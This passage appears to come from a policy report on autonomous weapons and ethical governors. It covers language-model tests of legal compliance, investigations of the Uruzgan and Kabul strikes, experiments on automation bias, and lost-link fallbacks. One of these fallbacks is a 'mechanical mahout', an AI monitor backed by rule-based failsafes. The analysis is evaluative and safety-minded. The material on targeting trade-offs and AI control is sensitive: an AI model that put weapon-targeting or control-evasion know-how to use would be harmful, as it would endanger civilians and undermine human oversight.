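| Correct verdicts | 88.9% | 71.1% |
| Lawful plans wrongly condemned | 6.2% | 20.0% |
| Unlawful plans missed | 15.7% | 37.1% |

This is decent evidence for Arkin's choice of explicit rules over general moral reasoning, though 27 cases is a small sample. Even with the checklist, the models missed about one unlawful plan in six. The lawyers had already turned proportionality into items to check, so the models had help with that judgement.

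Conflicting information is another weakness. When Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the facts in a scenario with contradictory reports, the score for Claude's tactical decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.48. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the rest. A governor should instead treat a contradiction as a reason to hold fire, especially when an enemy may be faking a hospital ship's signals.

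### Does the law ask a weapon to distinguish?

Wood thinks critics who demand near-perfect recognition have misread the law. Distinction applies to attacks, and a weapon doesn't attack anyone in the legal sense, because it only carries out a process that a human started. Nobody expects a bomb to recognise civilians, but the person who drops it has to choose a lawful target, limit the harm and check that it isn't excessive. Wood says anyone who launches an autonomous weapon has the same duties.

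Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths, with five to ten civilians working inside. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small autonomous drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms but would also shoot three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that the commander may use the drone and, other things being equal, must do so, since the law requires attackers to minimise civilian deaths.

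One objection is that the drone picks out the cleaner and shoots her, while the bomb kills her incidentally. Wood replies that the commander directs both weapons at the same command centre. If these are the only two options, he seems right that preferring the bomb would be perverse. But a remotely piloted drone, whose operator can recognise the cleaner's mop, might be better than either. Where there is a working link to an operator, the duty to minimise harm could count against using the autonomous drone.

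In an earlier essay, *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), Wood argues that a weapon is reliable or unreliable only for a particular task in the hands of a particular user. A rifle that never jams in a laboratory may jam in a desert, and a marine who cleans out the sand will get better results than a beginner. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest radio source in its search area. If it hits a civilian radar, it has worked as designed, and the mistake was to fire it there.

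This is a good argument against either banning or fielding a weapon because of a single test score. If commanders are responsible for knowing when the software fails, they need error rates for the sensor, weather and surroundings they expect. Wood's position therefore makes the shortage of published field results more worrying.

Critics doubt that armies will use the systems as carefully as Wood's argument requires. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that AI systems are hard to test by traditional means because their workings are opaque and formal methods and simulations can assess them only partly. It also argues that attacks at great speed and scale can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes a similar point about the school that a missile hit in Minab during the 2026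 war with Iran. AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but it helped turn it into a strike faster and left less opportunity to verify it.

The role of AI at Minab is still in dispute. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, cites reports of an internal US investigation that blamed outdated data and human error, not the technology. If outdated data was the problem, better image recognition might not have saved the school.

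### From the open sea to the city

The same software could be acceptable in one place and disastrous in another. The table gives a rough comparison and shows the kind of rule that would rely least on a governor's perception.

| Setting | Lawful targets among the objects in view | Likely mistakes | A fairly safe rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massed armour | Often most of them | Armoured ambulances, crews who have surrendered | Attack only tanks, inside the battle area |
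| Air defence | Nearly all fast incoming missiles, but few slow drones | Airliners, civilian drones | Attack only objects with a missile's speed and course |
| Open sea | Few, unless civilian ships have left | Merchant ships, fishing boats, crews who have surrendered | Attack only listed types of warship in a closed zone, once each |
| City | Very few | Almost anyone | Attack only people who are using weapons |

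In air defence, a missile looks easy to judge, because one heading for a ship can hardly be civilian. Drones are harder. Acharya, Goyette and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion*, simulated four robots defending an area as a team, with AI models classifying approaching objects from pictures. The models almost never engaged birds, but they often engaged civilian drones that resembled the attackers', though such a mistake usually destroys a machine with nobody on board. A real system might do worse, because the simulation was very simple, with flat terrain and perfect detection.

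Cities seem to be harder for language models too. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude scored 0.94 in open country or desert, 0.87 in coastal and mixed settings, and 0.80 in cities. The other eight models also did worse in cities than in the open. However, these scores measure tactics, such as choosing targets and timing an attack, so they provide little evidence of how legal compliance varies between settings.

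Sean Welsh is right that the sea is easier when the targets are large warships. Wood similarly thinks that nobody could reasonably mistake a naval combat vessel for a civilian ship. Small boats are less clear. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) gives the example of a fishing boat whose harpoon makes a classifier more confident that the boat is military. A display showing which part of the picture influenced the software lets a human operator spot the error, but a submerged vehicle out of contact has no operator to look at the display.

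Merchant ships create the same statistical problem as the crowd. If there were 3,000 warships alongside Welsh's 100,000 merchant ships, software that classified each type correctly 95% of the time would label 2,850 warships and 5,000 merchant ships as warships. A good sonar might do much better than 95%, and a vehicle can follow a ship for hours before deciding. But closing an area to civilian traffic would probably help more than better software, because the vehicle would be likely to meet fewer civilian ships.

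Welsh's claim is weakest on surrender. A ship can surrender by lowering its flag, and Wood adds that a crew can announce it over an open radio channel. A submerged vehicle can't detect either signal. Its sonar might detect that the engines have stopped, but a damaged warship could still be fighting with its engines stopped. Wood suggests that a weapon unable to recognise people who are out of the fight could be limited to a single strike. For a torpedo, that would mean disabling the second attack after a miss. This would spare a crew that surrendered after the first attack, but also let some enemy ships escape.

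### Results that would change minds

Defenders of ethical governors should lose confidence if, in a realistic trial, a complete weapon attacked more protected people or objects than trained crews did in the same scenes. The trial would need the same proportion of bystanders as real combat, along with bad weather, decoys and surrenders that the developers hadn't seen. Critics who think software can't tell lawful attacks from unlawful ones should reconsider if independent testers found that the weapon attacked fewer protected people or objects than the crews did, and published the error rates. People who object to any machine deciding to kill would still have no reason to change their minds.

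To be 95% confident that a weapon attacks marked ambulances less than once in 1,000 encounters, testers would need a trial of about 3,000 encounters without a single attack. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the trial.

The most useful test of Welsh's vehicle would be at sea among merchant ships, fishing boats and a hospital ship with misleading signals. If the vehicle kept misidentifying them even in a closed zone, the best case for an autonomous weapon with a governor would be in doubt.

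Wood's argument depends on commanders knowing a weapon's limits, so it needs a different test. Officers could predict where the weapon would fail before each trial, and researchers could compare their predictions with the results. Officers who were usually right could keep the weapon away from places where it would kill the wrong people. But if the failures often surprised them, good average accuracy wouldn't be enough to justify sending the weapon out alone.

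## Do human operators judge well, and do they use machine advice well?

Software that misjudges attacks could still be worth having if people misjudge them more often. Sean Welsh's view of piloted weapons therefore depends on how often their crews attack the wrong people, but nobody seems to have published that rate. The best evidence about crews comes from official investigations of strikes that went badly wrong. Most of the evidence about how people use machine advice comes from simulated tasks.

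### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians were driving through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan before dawn. The passengers included shopkeepers, students and families visiting relatives. A dozen American special forces soldiers had landed near the village of Khod, a few miles away. A Predator crew in Nevada followed the vehicles for over three hours and radioed what they saw to the soldiers, whose captain could order an attack. Video analysts in Florida, called "screeners", watched the same video and typed messages to the crew.

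The captain eventually ordered two helicopters to fire. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 deaths. According to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, the Americans counted 15 or 16 dead men, while village elders counted 23 dead, including boys aged three and four. The timeline below draws on that article and on Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay that examines the investigators' interviews and transcripts.

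| Time | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 5:08 | Two drivers flashed their headlights | Six minutes later, the captain's team said he intended to destroy the vehicles |
| 5:36–5:38 | The screeners reported one child, then two | The camera operator doubted it, and the pilot radioed "two possible children" |
| 6:17 | The passengers stopped to pray | The crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban |
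| 7:10 | The screeners wrote that the vehicles were too far away to be flanking the soldiers | The pilot didn't pass this on |
| 7:38–7:40 | The screeners counted 21 "military-age males" and two possible children, then only one adolescent | The captain decided he had positively identified an enemy force |
| After 8:20 | A military lawyer in Kandahar advised that there were insufficient grounds for an airstrike | His headquarters planned to stop and search the vehicles, but the captain didn't know |
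| Just before 9:00 | The vehicles reached an open stretch of road | The captain ordered the attack |

The crew interpreted almost everything as evidence of guilt. When the infrared camera showed cold patches on the men's chests, the pilot suggested they were hiding weapons under their clothes. When the men got out without rifles, the crew supposed they had left the rifles in the vehicles. U.S. Forces Afghanistan concluded that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the group wasn't an attacking force. It also blamed command posts for failing to analyse the situation and give the captain the evidence that the vehicles weren't a threat.

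The crew received good warnings from human screeners. The screeners had no radio link to the captain, so the pilot decided what the captain heard. An advisor that displayed its warnings only in Nevada might have done no better. It would have been more useful if it also sent each warning straight to the captain.

A warning about distance would have been the easiest to automate. The captain could attack only if the group posed an imminent threat. One of the investigators said the vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres away at first and 15 kilometres away when the missiles hit. Geographical Imaginations reports very different estimates of how soon the vehicles could have reached the soldiers. The captain thought 15 to 20 minutes, a staff officer 35 to 45 minutes, and one of the helicopter pilots about three hours. A colonel who pressed for a strike believed the vehicles were getting closer, although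 an icon on the video showed their direction.

A simple program could have tracked the vehicles' distance from Khod and warned that it was growing. The warning might not have been enough, because the crew had already explained the change of direction as a flanking manoeuvre. A programmer would also have had to define "imminent". Even the lawyer who advised against the strike later told investigators that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat throughout.

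The advisor would have known much less about who was in the vehicles. It would have had to rely on blurred video or on what people typed in, such as "21 military-age males". If the captain had also entered the weapons he believed the crew had seen, a check of the rules might well have found nothing wrong.

A checklist might even have made things worse. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, studied the transcripts and argues that the personnel were trying to satisfy the rules instead of asking whether these people were civilians. They needed to find weapons, men of fighting age and movement that looked tactical, so they looked for each of these. "We really need PID," said the soldier coordinating the aircraft, "to start dropping." (PID is positive identification.)

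Holder's claim that nobody considered that the passengers might not be insurgents is slightly overstated, since the screeners and the lawyer both had doubts. But the argument is a serious problem for a rule-based advisor. If the advisor had displayed "weapon not confirmed", this crew would probably have taken that as a reason to look harder for a weapon.

### Kabul, August 2021

The Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021 hit a white Toyota Corolla and killed ten civilians. The operators thought the car contained Islamic State fighters and explosives, Stars and Stripes (2021) reported. One of the dead, Zemerai Ahmadi, was an aid worker for an American humanitarian organisation, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021).

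The military had watched Ahmadi for eight hours, according to The Intercept (2021), so the crew's mistake didn't come from having only seconds to decide. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led a review that included interviews with 29 people. He attributed the mistake to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks.

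CBS News reports that the video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch, but nobody noticed. Software might have helped by marking the child on the screen, which would have given the crew a reason to look again while they could still hold fire. But it would have had to recognise a small figure from the air without raising so many false alarms in a crowded city that the crew ignored them.

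*Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (Roll Call, 2021) reports that Said found no violation of the law of war. If that finding is right, an advisor that checked the rules but accepted the operators' beliefs about the car and the people nearby would have found none either. To correct those beliefs, it would have needed information that the operators lacked or had overlooked, such as who employed Ahmadi.

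The full report is classified, so outsiders can't check how the operators became so confident. According to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said pointed out that the reviewers had weeks to study data that the operators had to assess in hours. Said also warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from such an unusual one. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues instead that the strike raises deep questions about the programme's methods.

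Uruzgan gives some support to the critics, because the people involved also settled on a story early and failed to pass on information that contradicted it. Still, two disasters can't show how often crews make such mistakes, and investigators rarely study the attacks that a crew rightly called off. Holder recommends that states also release transcripts of ordinary operations, which would make it easier to estimate an error rate.

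### What people do when a machine disagrees

The Predator crew at Uruzgan dismissed good advice from people. In experiments, people also often accept bad advice from machines, which researchers call automation bias. They call the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's good advice, algorithm aversion.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming results. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, though it had told participants that it could make mistakes.

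| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Initial answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference in the online experiment. Participants changed their answers about 68% of the time when a humanoid robot disagreed and 65% of the time when the disagreement appeared as text from a plain machine.

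The participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They rated their initial confidence at only about 55 out of 100, couldn't look at the marked picture again and never found out who had been right. Deferring to a better judge makes sense in those conditions, but they were wrong to believe, without any evidence, that the robot was one. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task doesn't resemble real military procedures. The participants were students and members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong. A real crew has training and can often zoom in, wait or ask someone else, but it may also be tired or afraid for the troops it is protecting.

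In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested a much larger sample of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

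People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them, so it isn't directly comparable to the much higher figure for the robot's influence. If the advice disagreed with them about half the time and they rarely switched otherwise, they changed their answers in up to 46% of disagreements. Some of those changes were improvements, because the advice was often right.

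Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background in AI were the most likely to change their answers in response to AI advice. In their model, the chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round right switched in response to AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every one wrong.

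### Do military participants do better?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the comparison group. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the researchers' model predicts that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the comparison group would follow it.

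This result supports trust in military operators, but training may not fully explain it. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the comparison group got 52%, barely better than guessing. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference. The two surveys were also three years apart, during which many people became more familiar with AI. The results may not apply to experienced drone crews, since the cadets lacked that experience.

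Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would be a serious problem for an advisor. The figure is probably misleading, though, because it seems to include rounds where a cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice.

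The cadets switched more often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the source was an AI or a human made little difference.

An ethical advisor might influence what people value as well as what they believe about a target. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work with an advisor for three months in a realistic command-and-control exercise. The advisor was a robot for 41 of them and a human for the rest. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war.

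The advisor first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, and 30 cadets changed their answers. When the advisor then recommended minimising civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again, and 16 of them returned to their original answers. The robot and human advisors were about equally influential, even though some cadets wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals.

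The experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to the advisor, because no group answered three times without advice and everyone heard the two recommendations in the same order. But it suggests that the wording of a warning matters. A display that emphasised total casualties might move some officers towards an attack that the law forbids, because the law doesn't let them trade civilians for soldiers one for one.

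How well people could check the target for themselves may explain much of the variation in these results. The Australian trainees who played gunners could see the person in front of them, and mock AI labels made no significant difference to their decisions. The cadets at West Point did well in rounds where they could compare the aircraft with a guide. People gave way to the machine's advice most often when they had only a vague memory of a picture to rely on. An operator may therefore resist bad advice fairly well with clear video, but poorly with blurred images like those the Predator crew had at Uruzgan.

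### When approval is only nominal

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automatic tracking and its system for telling friend from foe, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The accidents are evidence from combat, but they don't isolate automation bias, because if an army tells its crews to trust a system too much, the error is mainly the army's.

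Rejecting correct machine advice can be just as deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Making crews more sceptical of machines in general could therefore cause some disasters while preventing others.

In Gaza, the dispute is about whether people reviewed targets properly. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine quoted anonymous intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that suggested people to attack. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

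Citing a later investigation by The Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They say the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Outsiders can't settle this without records of review times. But their account isn't entirely reassuring, because if commanders accepted a low level of confidence, an analyst could spend an hour on each target, apply the standard correctly and still approve many of the wrong people.

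### How an advisor could make things worse

An advisor can prevent an unlawful attack only if the operator follows its advice. But an operator who always follows it will also follow bad advice, and may come to assume that an attack is acceptable if no warning appears. The argument for adding an advisor as a redundant check depends on the operator staying as careful as before.

Suppose crews consider 1,000 unlawful attacks and would recognise 90% of them as unlawful without help. An advisor flags 80% of the same attacks, and its misses are unrelated to theirs.

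| How the crews behave | Unlawful attacks that go ahead |
|---|---|
| They have no advisor | 100 |
| They heed every warning and stay just as careful | 20 |
| They stay careful but ignore half the warnings about attacks they would have approved | 60 |
| They heed every warning but catch only half the attacks that trigger none | 100 |
| They heed every warning and approve everything else | 200 |

In the last case, the advisor doubled the number of unlawful attacks, even though all its warnings were correct and the crews obeyed them.

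The experiments provide almost no evidence about errors of omission, in which an operator fails to act because no alert appeared. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could measure only errors of commission, in which an operator acts on bad advice. They also cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A more accurate advisor could therefore make its users less careful, though it would also make fewer mistakes for them to catch.

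### Designs that might help

The popular idea of having the operator answer before seeing the advice isn't enough on its own. Holbrook's participants all answered first, and most still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. Answering first may still help a little, but these experiments can't show whether it does, because none included a group that saw the advice first.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest going further, by requiring operators to think for a period before the advice appears or by showing it only on request. Other researchers found that such measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals, a task very different from combat. Showing advice only on request also seems a poor choice for weapons, because a crew that is sure it has found the Taliban won't ask for it.

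Another option is to display only warnings and never a recommendation to fire. Some indirect evidence supports this. In both of Holbrook's experiments, people were more willing to change their minds after identifying an enemy than after identifying civilians. The odds of reversing the decision about firing were roughly twice as high, based on the models. A warning to hold fire may therefore have more influence than a mistaken recommendation to shoot. But a system that only warns relies heavily on operators not treating the absence of a warning as permission to fire.

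Explaining a machine's advice can help or hurt the operator's judgment. According to Kahn and colleagues, research on automation bias favours designs that make people check the machine's output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. "The no-strike list has a hospital at these coordinates" is probably a better warning than "Civilian presence likely, 87%", because only the first gives the operator something to check.

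Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values together, since their cadets' judgments shifted one way and then the other when they heard one consideration at a time. The West Point results also support telling operators how well developers have tested the advisor, preferably in conditions like those the operators see on the screen. Neither team compared its suggestion with another design in a realistic targeting exercise.

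To measure the effect of missing warnings, trainers could switch the warnings off in some exercises without telling the crews and count how many unlawful attacks the crews still caught. In the hypothetical example, the advisor does more harm than good if crews catch fewer than half of the attacks it misses. An air force would need to know that proportion for its own crews before it could say that an advisor had made them safer.

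## What should a weapon do when it loses its link?

An advisor helps only while the crew has a link to the weapon. Once jamming, terrain or a fault cuts that link, nobody can approve an attack, read a warning or call off a strike already under way. Sean Welsh suggested that a governor on a piloted weapon could take over at that point. How good the governor must be depends on what the designers let the weapon do without a link.

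They have roughly four options, which leave more and more to the software:

| Option | What a human has decided | What the software must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Return, loiter or abort | Not to attack without a link | Where to fly and where to come down |
| Finish an attack on a pre-selected target | Which target to hit | Whether the object ahead is still that target |
| Finish it only if a governor permits | Which target to hit | Also whether the attack is still lawful |
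| Search for new targets | At most an area and some kinds of target | What to attack, and whether attacking it is lawful |

If the weapon aborts by default when it loses its link, it doesn't need a governor to handle the loss. If it may choose new targets, its fallback software has to be as good as the governor of a weapon built to act alone, because earlier human control doesn't make a hospital any easier for the software to recognise.

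The best argument against always aborting is that reliable links may be scarce in some wars. If every drone turned back when jammed, an air force might have few it could use. An article in War on the Rocks calls autonomous weapons "increasingly critical" as the US military prepares for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It stresses the human judgement that goes into authorising force before launch.

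### Returning, waiting or giving up

The crew of a large remotely piloted aircraft such as the Reaper programs a lost-link route in advance and can update it during the flight. If the link is lost for longer than a set time, the autopilot follows this route, typically to a holding point where the crew can try to reconnect, and eventually towards an airfield. The aircraft doesn't start new attacks, because it releases weapons only on the crew's command.

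A lost link is harder to handle when a missile is already in the air. If the missile follows a laser spot from the drone, the drone's software has to either keep the spot on the target or move it somewhere safe. Designers need to choose in advance, since the crew may lose the link in the seconds between firing and impact.

The ethicist Peter Lee, in *An Ethics Framework for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recommends that future autonomous aircraft return home automatically "where possible". Ships and ground vehicles should instead be able to shut down safely if a malfunction could make them release weapons without a target.

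Returning isn't always possible. In September 2009, an American crew lost control of a Reaper over Afghanistan, and a US fighter shot it down as it headed for the border. Jammers often block satellite navigation as well as the control link, so a drone may be unable to find its way home. Small attack drones usually have no real return procedure. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that most uncrewed systems that lose their link become "scrap that falls out of the sky or drifts off course". An abort can therefore kill people too, especially if the warhead stays armed.

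Loitering gives the link time to recover, but it burns fuel and makes the aircraft an easy target. A rule to abort whenever the link is down would effectively prevent Welsh's submerged vehicle from attacking, because it is out of contact most of the time.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

In *Russia's War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, Shekhovtsov attributes the rapid development of drones in the war in Ukraine mainly to jamming. Some drones now trail an optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect, so the pilot keeps control until impact. Others use terminal guidance, in which software flies the last part of the attack.

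The pilot flies the drone towards a target and marks it on the video. The software then follows the marked object from frame to frame and steers towards it. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, relaying a May 2026 report by BFBS Forces News, describes drones that steer themselves this way over the final several hundred metres. They can lock on to vehicles or people and continue the attack under heavy jamming. A low-flying drone is also most likely to lose its signal behind a hill or trees during this final stretch.

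A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 400 metres in about 14 seconds, so the human decision is still recent when the drone hits. This makes terminal guidance a modest form of autonomy. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked similarly. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), they could pursue a selected target after losing their connection, but operators mostly flew them by hand and gave up control only for the final dive.

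Use of such software seems to have grown quickly. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described both sides as still racing to develop and deploy AI drones. A year later, CSIS called automatic target recognition and navigation assistance "already routine" in Ukraine, and Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) reported that autonomous attack drones were hitting Russian supply lines hard. CSIS also reports that drones of all kinds carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides and that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands a month. Neither CSIS nor Trench Art gives the share of drones that can finish an attack without a link.

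Hit rates are even less certain. Commonly quoted estimates from 2025 are 10–20% for small drones that a pilot flies by hand and 70–80% for drones with AI guidance. If they are right, an army needs about seven hand-flown drones for each hit, or one or two guided ones. But these estimates don't seem to come from controlled trials, and a drone's chances depend heavily on jamming, weather and the pilot. No firmer public figure for 2026 seems to exist.

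A hit rate also doesn't measure how often the drone hit something lawful. A tracker can switch from one truck to a similar one that passes in front of it, and the strike may still count as a hit. The problem is more serious with people, because a soldier can surrender in a second or two. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* quotes a captured Russian who saw no Ukrainian soldiers, "only drones", until he surrendered. A soldier like him can't surrender to a drone that has lost its link and can't recognise raised hands.

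### Drones that do more than finish the attack

In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters. Just Security reports that operators still picked the final groups of targets, but that each drone could adjust its path, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate by itself after losing the signal. An operator who chooses a row of parked bombers has made most of the decision, even if the software chooses which bomber to hit. The software would have much more to decide if the row also contained a civilian airliner.

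Just Security describes Russia's V2U as an autonomous drone that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U near Pokrovsk in October 2025, and that in 2026 Russia unveiled another drone that strikes targets on its own, the Geran-4.

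It is unclear how well these drones work. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes closest, but later in the same report says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Accounts of the Turkish Kargu-2 also conflict. A 2021 UN report on Libya described its use against supply convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to the operator. Some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous, which its manufacturer disputes. Outsiders often can't tell from a wreck or a video whether a human or the weapon started the attack.

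### The same governor with two different jobs

Suppose 400 sorties lose their link after the crews have chosen their targets. By the time the weapons arrive, 5% of those targets have become unlawful, perhaps because an ambulance has pulled up or the soldiers have surrendered. A governor blocks 80% of unlawful attacks but also 10% of lawful ones.

In the last row of the table, each weapon instead finds one new candidate, and half of the candidates are unlawful.

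| What the weapons do | Lawful strikes | Unlawful strikes | Unlawful share of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | 0 | 0 | None |
| Finish the attack unchecked | 380 | 20 | 5% |
| Finish it if the governor permits | 342 | 4 | 1.2% |
| Attack a new candidate if the governor permits | 180 | 40 | 18% |

For the pre-selected targets, the governor prevents 16 unlawful strikes but also 38 lawful ones. That seems worthwhile unless the targets are about to fire on someone.

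When the weapons look for new targets, the same governor lets through ten times as many unlawful strikes, which is worse than finishing the original attacks with no governor. This happens because crews had already removed most of the unlawful targets from the original attacks, but nobody has screened the new ones. The governor is as accurate as before. To get the unlawful share back down to 1.2%, it would have to block about 99% of unlawful attacks instead of 80%.

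Unlawful strikes become more likely if a weapon can keep searching after the governor blocks an attack, because each new candidate is another chance for the governor to make a mistake. If all 400 weapons kept looking until they fired, they would make about 327 lawful strikes and 73 unlawful ones. A designer could reduce the number of unlawful strikes by sending a weapon home after the governor first blocks an attack.

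These results depend heavily on the assumption that half of the candidates are unlawful. In a closed naval zone, only 1% might be. The governor would then permit about 356 lawful strikes and one unlawful one, which is better than finishing the old attacks in the example. So letting a weapon search for warships in such a zone could be safer than letting it finish an attack on a car in a city.

How long ago the crew made its decision also matters. Suppose 5% of the remaining lawful targets become unlawful every ten minutes. After an hour, about 26% would be unlawful. After the 14 seconds of terminal guidance, only about 0.1% would be, and a governor with the same error rates would block roughly 100 lawful attacks for each unlawful one it prevented. On these assumptions, a governor is hardly worth fitting for the last few seconds but is very useful long after the decision. A steady rate is doubtful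 for soldiers, though, because the sight of an approaching drone may be what makes them surrender.

A sensible rule would therefore give each approval an expiry time, perhaps hours for a fixed radar station and a minute or less for a car. Until the approval expires, the governor's task is simpler than it would be on a fully autonomous weapon, because the crew has already identified the target. The software mainly has to compare the scene with the one the crew approved and stop if something important has changed. An embedded veto might be enough for this, though not for a weapon that chooses its own targets.

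### The mechanical mahout

In *War Elephants*, Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) propose a fallback that learns from people instead of starting from written rules. Ancient armies used elephants that could act for themselves, and some put soldiers on the elephant's back to fight while its handler, the mahout, concentrated on controlling the animal. Feldman and colleagues want a similar division of labour, in which soldiers would supervise the weapons and separate operators would watch how the weapons' AI behaved, switching between models or turning one off when it went wrong.

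The "mechanical mahout" is a second AI that trains alongside those operators in simulations and live exercises. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose software can run silently while a person drives. While the link works, the mahout only monitors the weapon, and may warn the operators if it seems to be departing from its rules of engagement. When the link fails, the mahout takes over supervising the weapon and follows the pattern of the operators' earlier decisions.

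Training software by having it watch good operators is attractive because they know more than they can write down. For example, they may pause because a street looks too quiet, and no rule in Ronald Arkin's governor covers that. But Feldman and colleagues report no experiment, so it is unknown whether software could learn such habits this way.

Agreement with the operator would be a misleading test of the AI. Suppose the operators in the example would have correctly refused all 20 unlawful attacks and approved the other 380. An AI that approved everything would agree with them 95% of the time and prevent none of the unlawful attacks. The AI would also have fewer refusals than approvals to learn from, even though the refusals matter most.

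The mahout may lack the information that led an operator to refuse. For example, a ground commander might have radioed that friendly troops had moved into the building. If the mahout learned only from the video, it would have no way to connect the refusal to that message, and once the link failed, no such message could reach the weapon anyway. The mahout would also copy operators' bad habits. If it had trained with the Predator crew at Uruzgan, it might have learned to treat prayer as a sign of hostility.

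*War Elephants* itself contains a good argument against relying on imitation. When Antigonus Gonatas besieged Megara in 266 BC, the defenders covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them at the elephants, which panicked and fled. Feldman and colleagues draw the lesson that AI models are unlikely to cope well with things outside their training. That applies to the mahout as much as to the weapon, because the mahout would learn mostly while the link was working and take over when an enemy was disrupting it.

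They do anticipate part of this problem. They warn that the mahout could drift from its task, and they want a conventional, rule-based failsafe to take over if the mahout behaves oddly or goes too long without supervision. If information is ambiguous or contradictory, the failsafe might withdraw the weapon. If many of the AI models show the same anomaly at once, the weapons should disengage. The proposal therefore backs up the mahout with something much like a governor, and backs that up with an abort.

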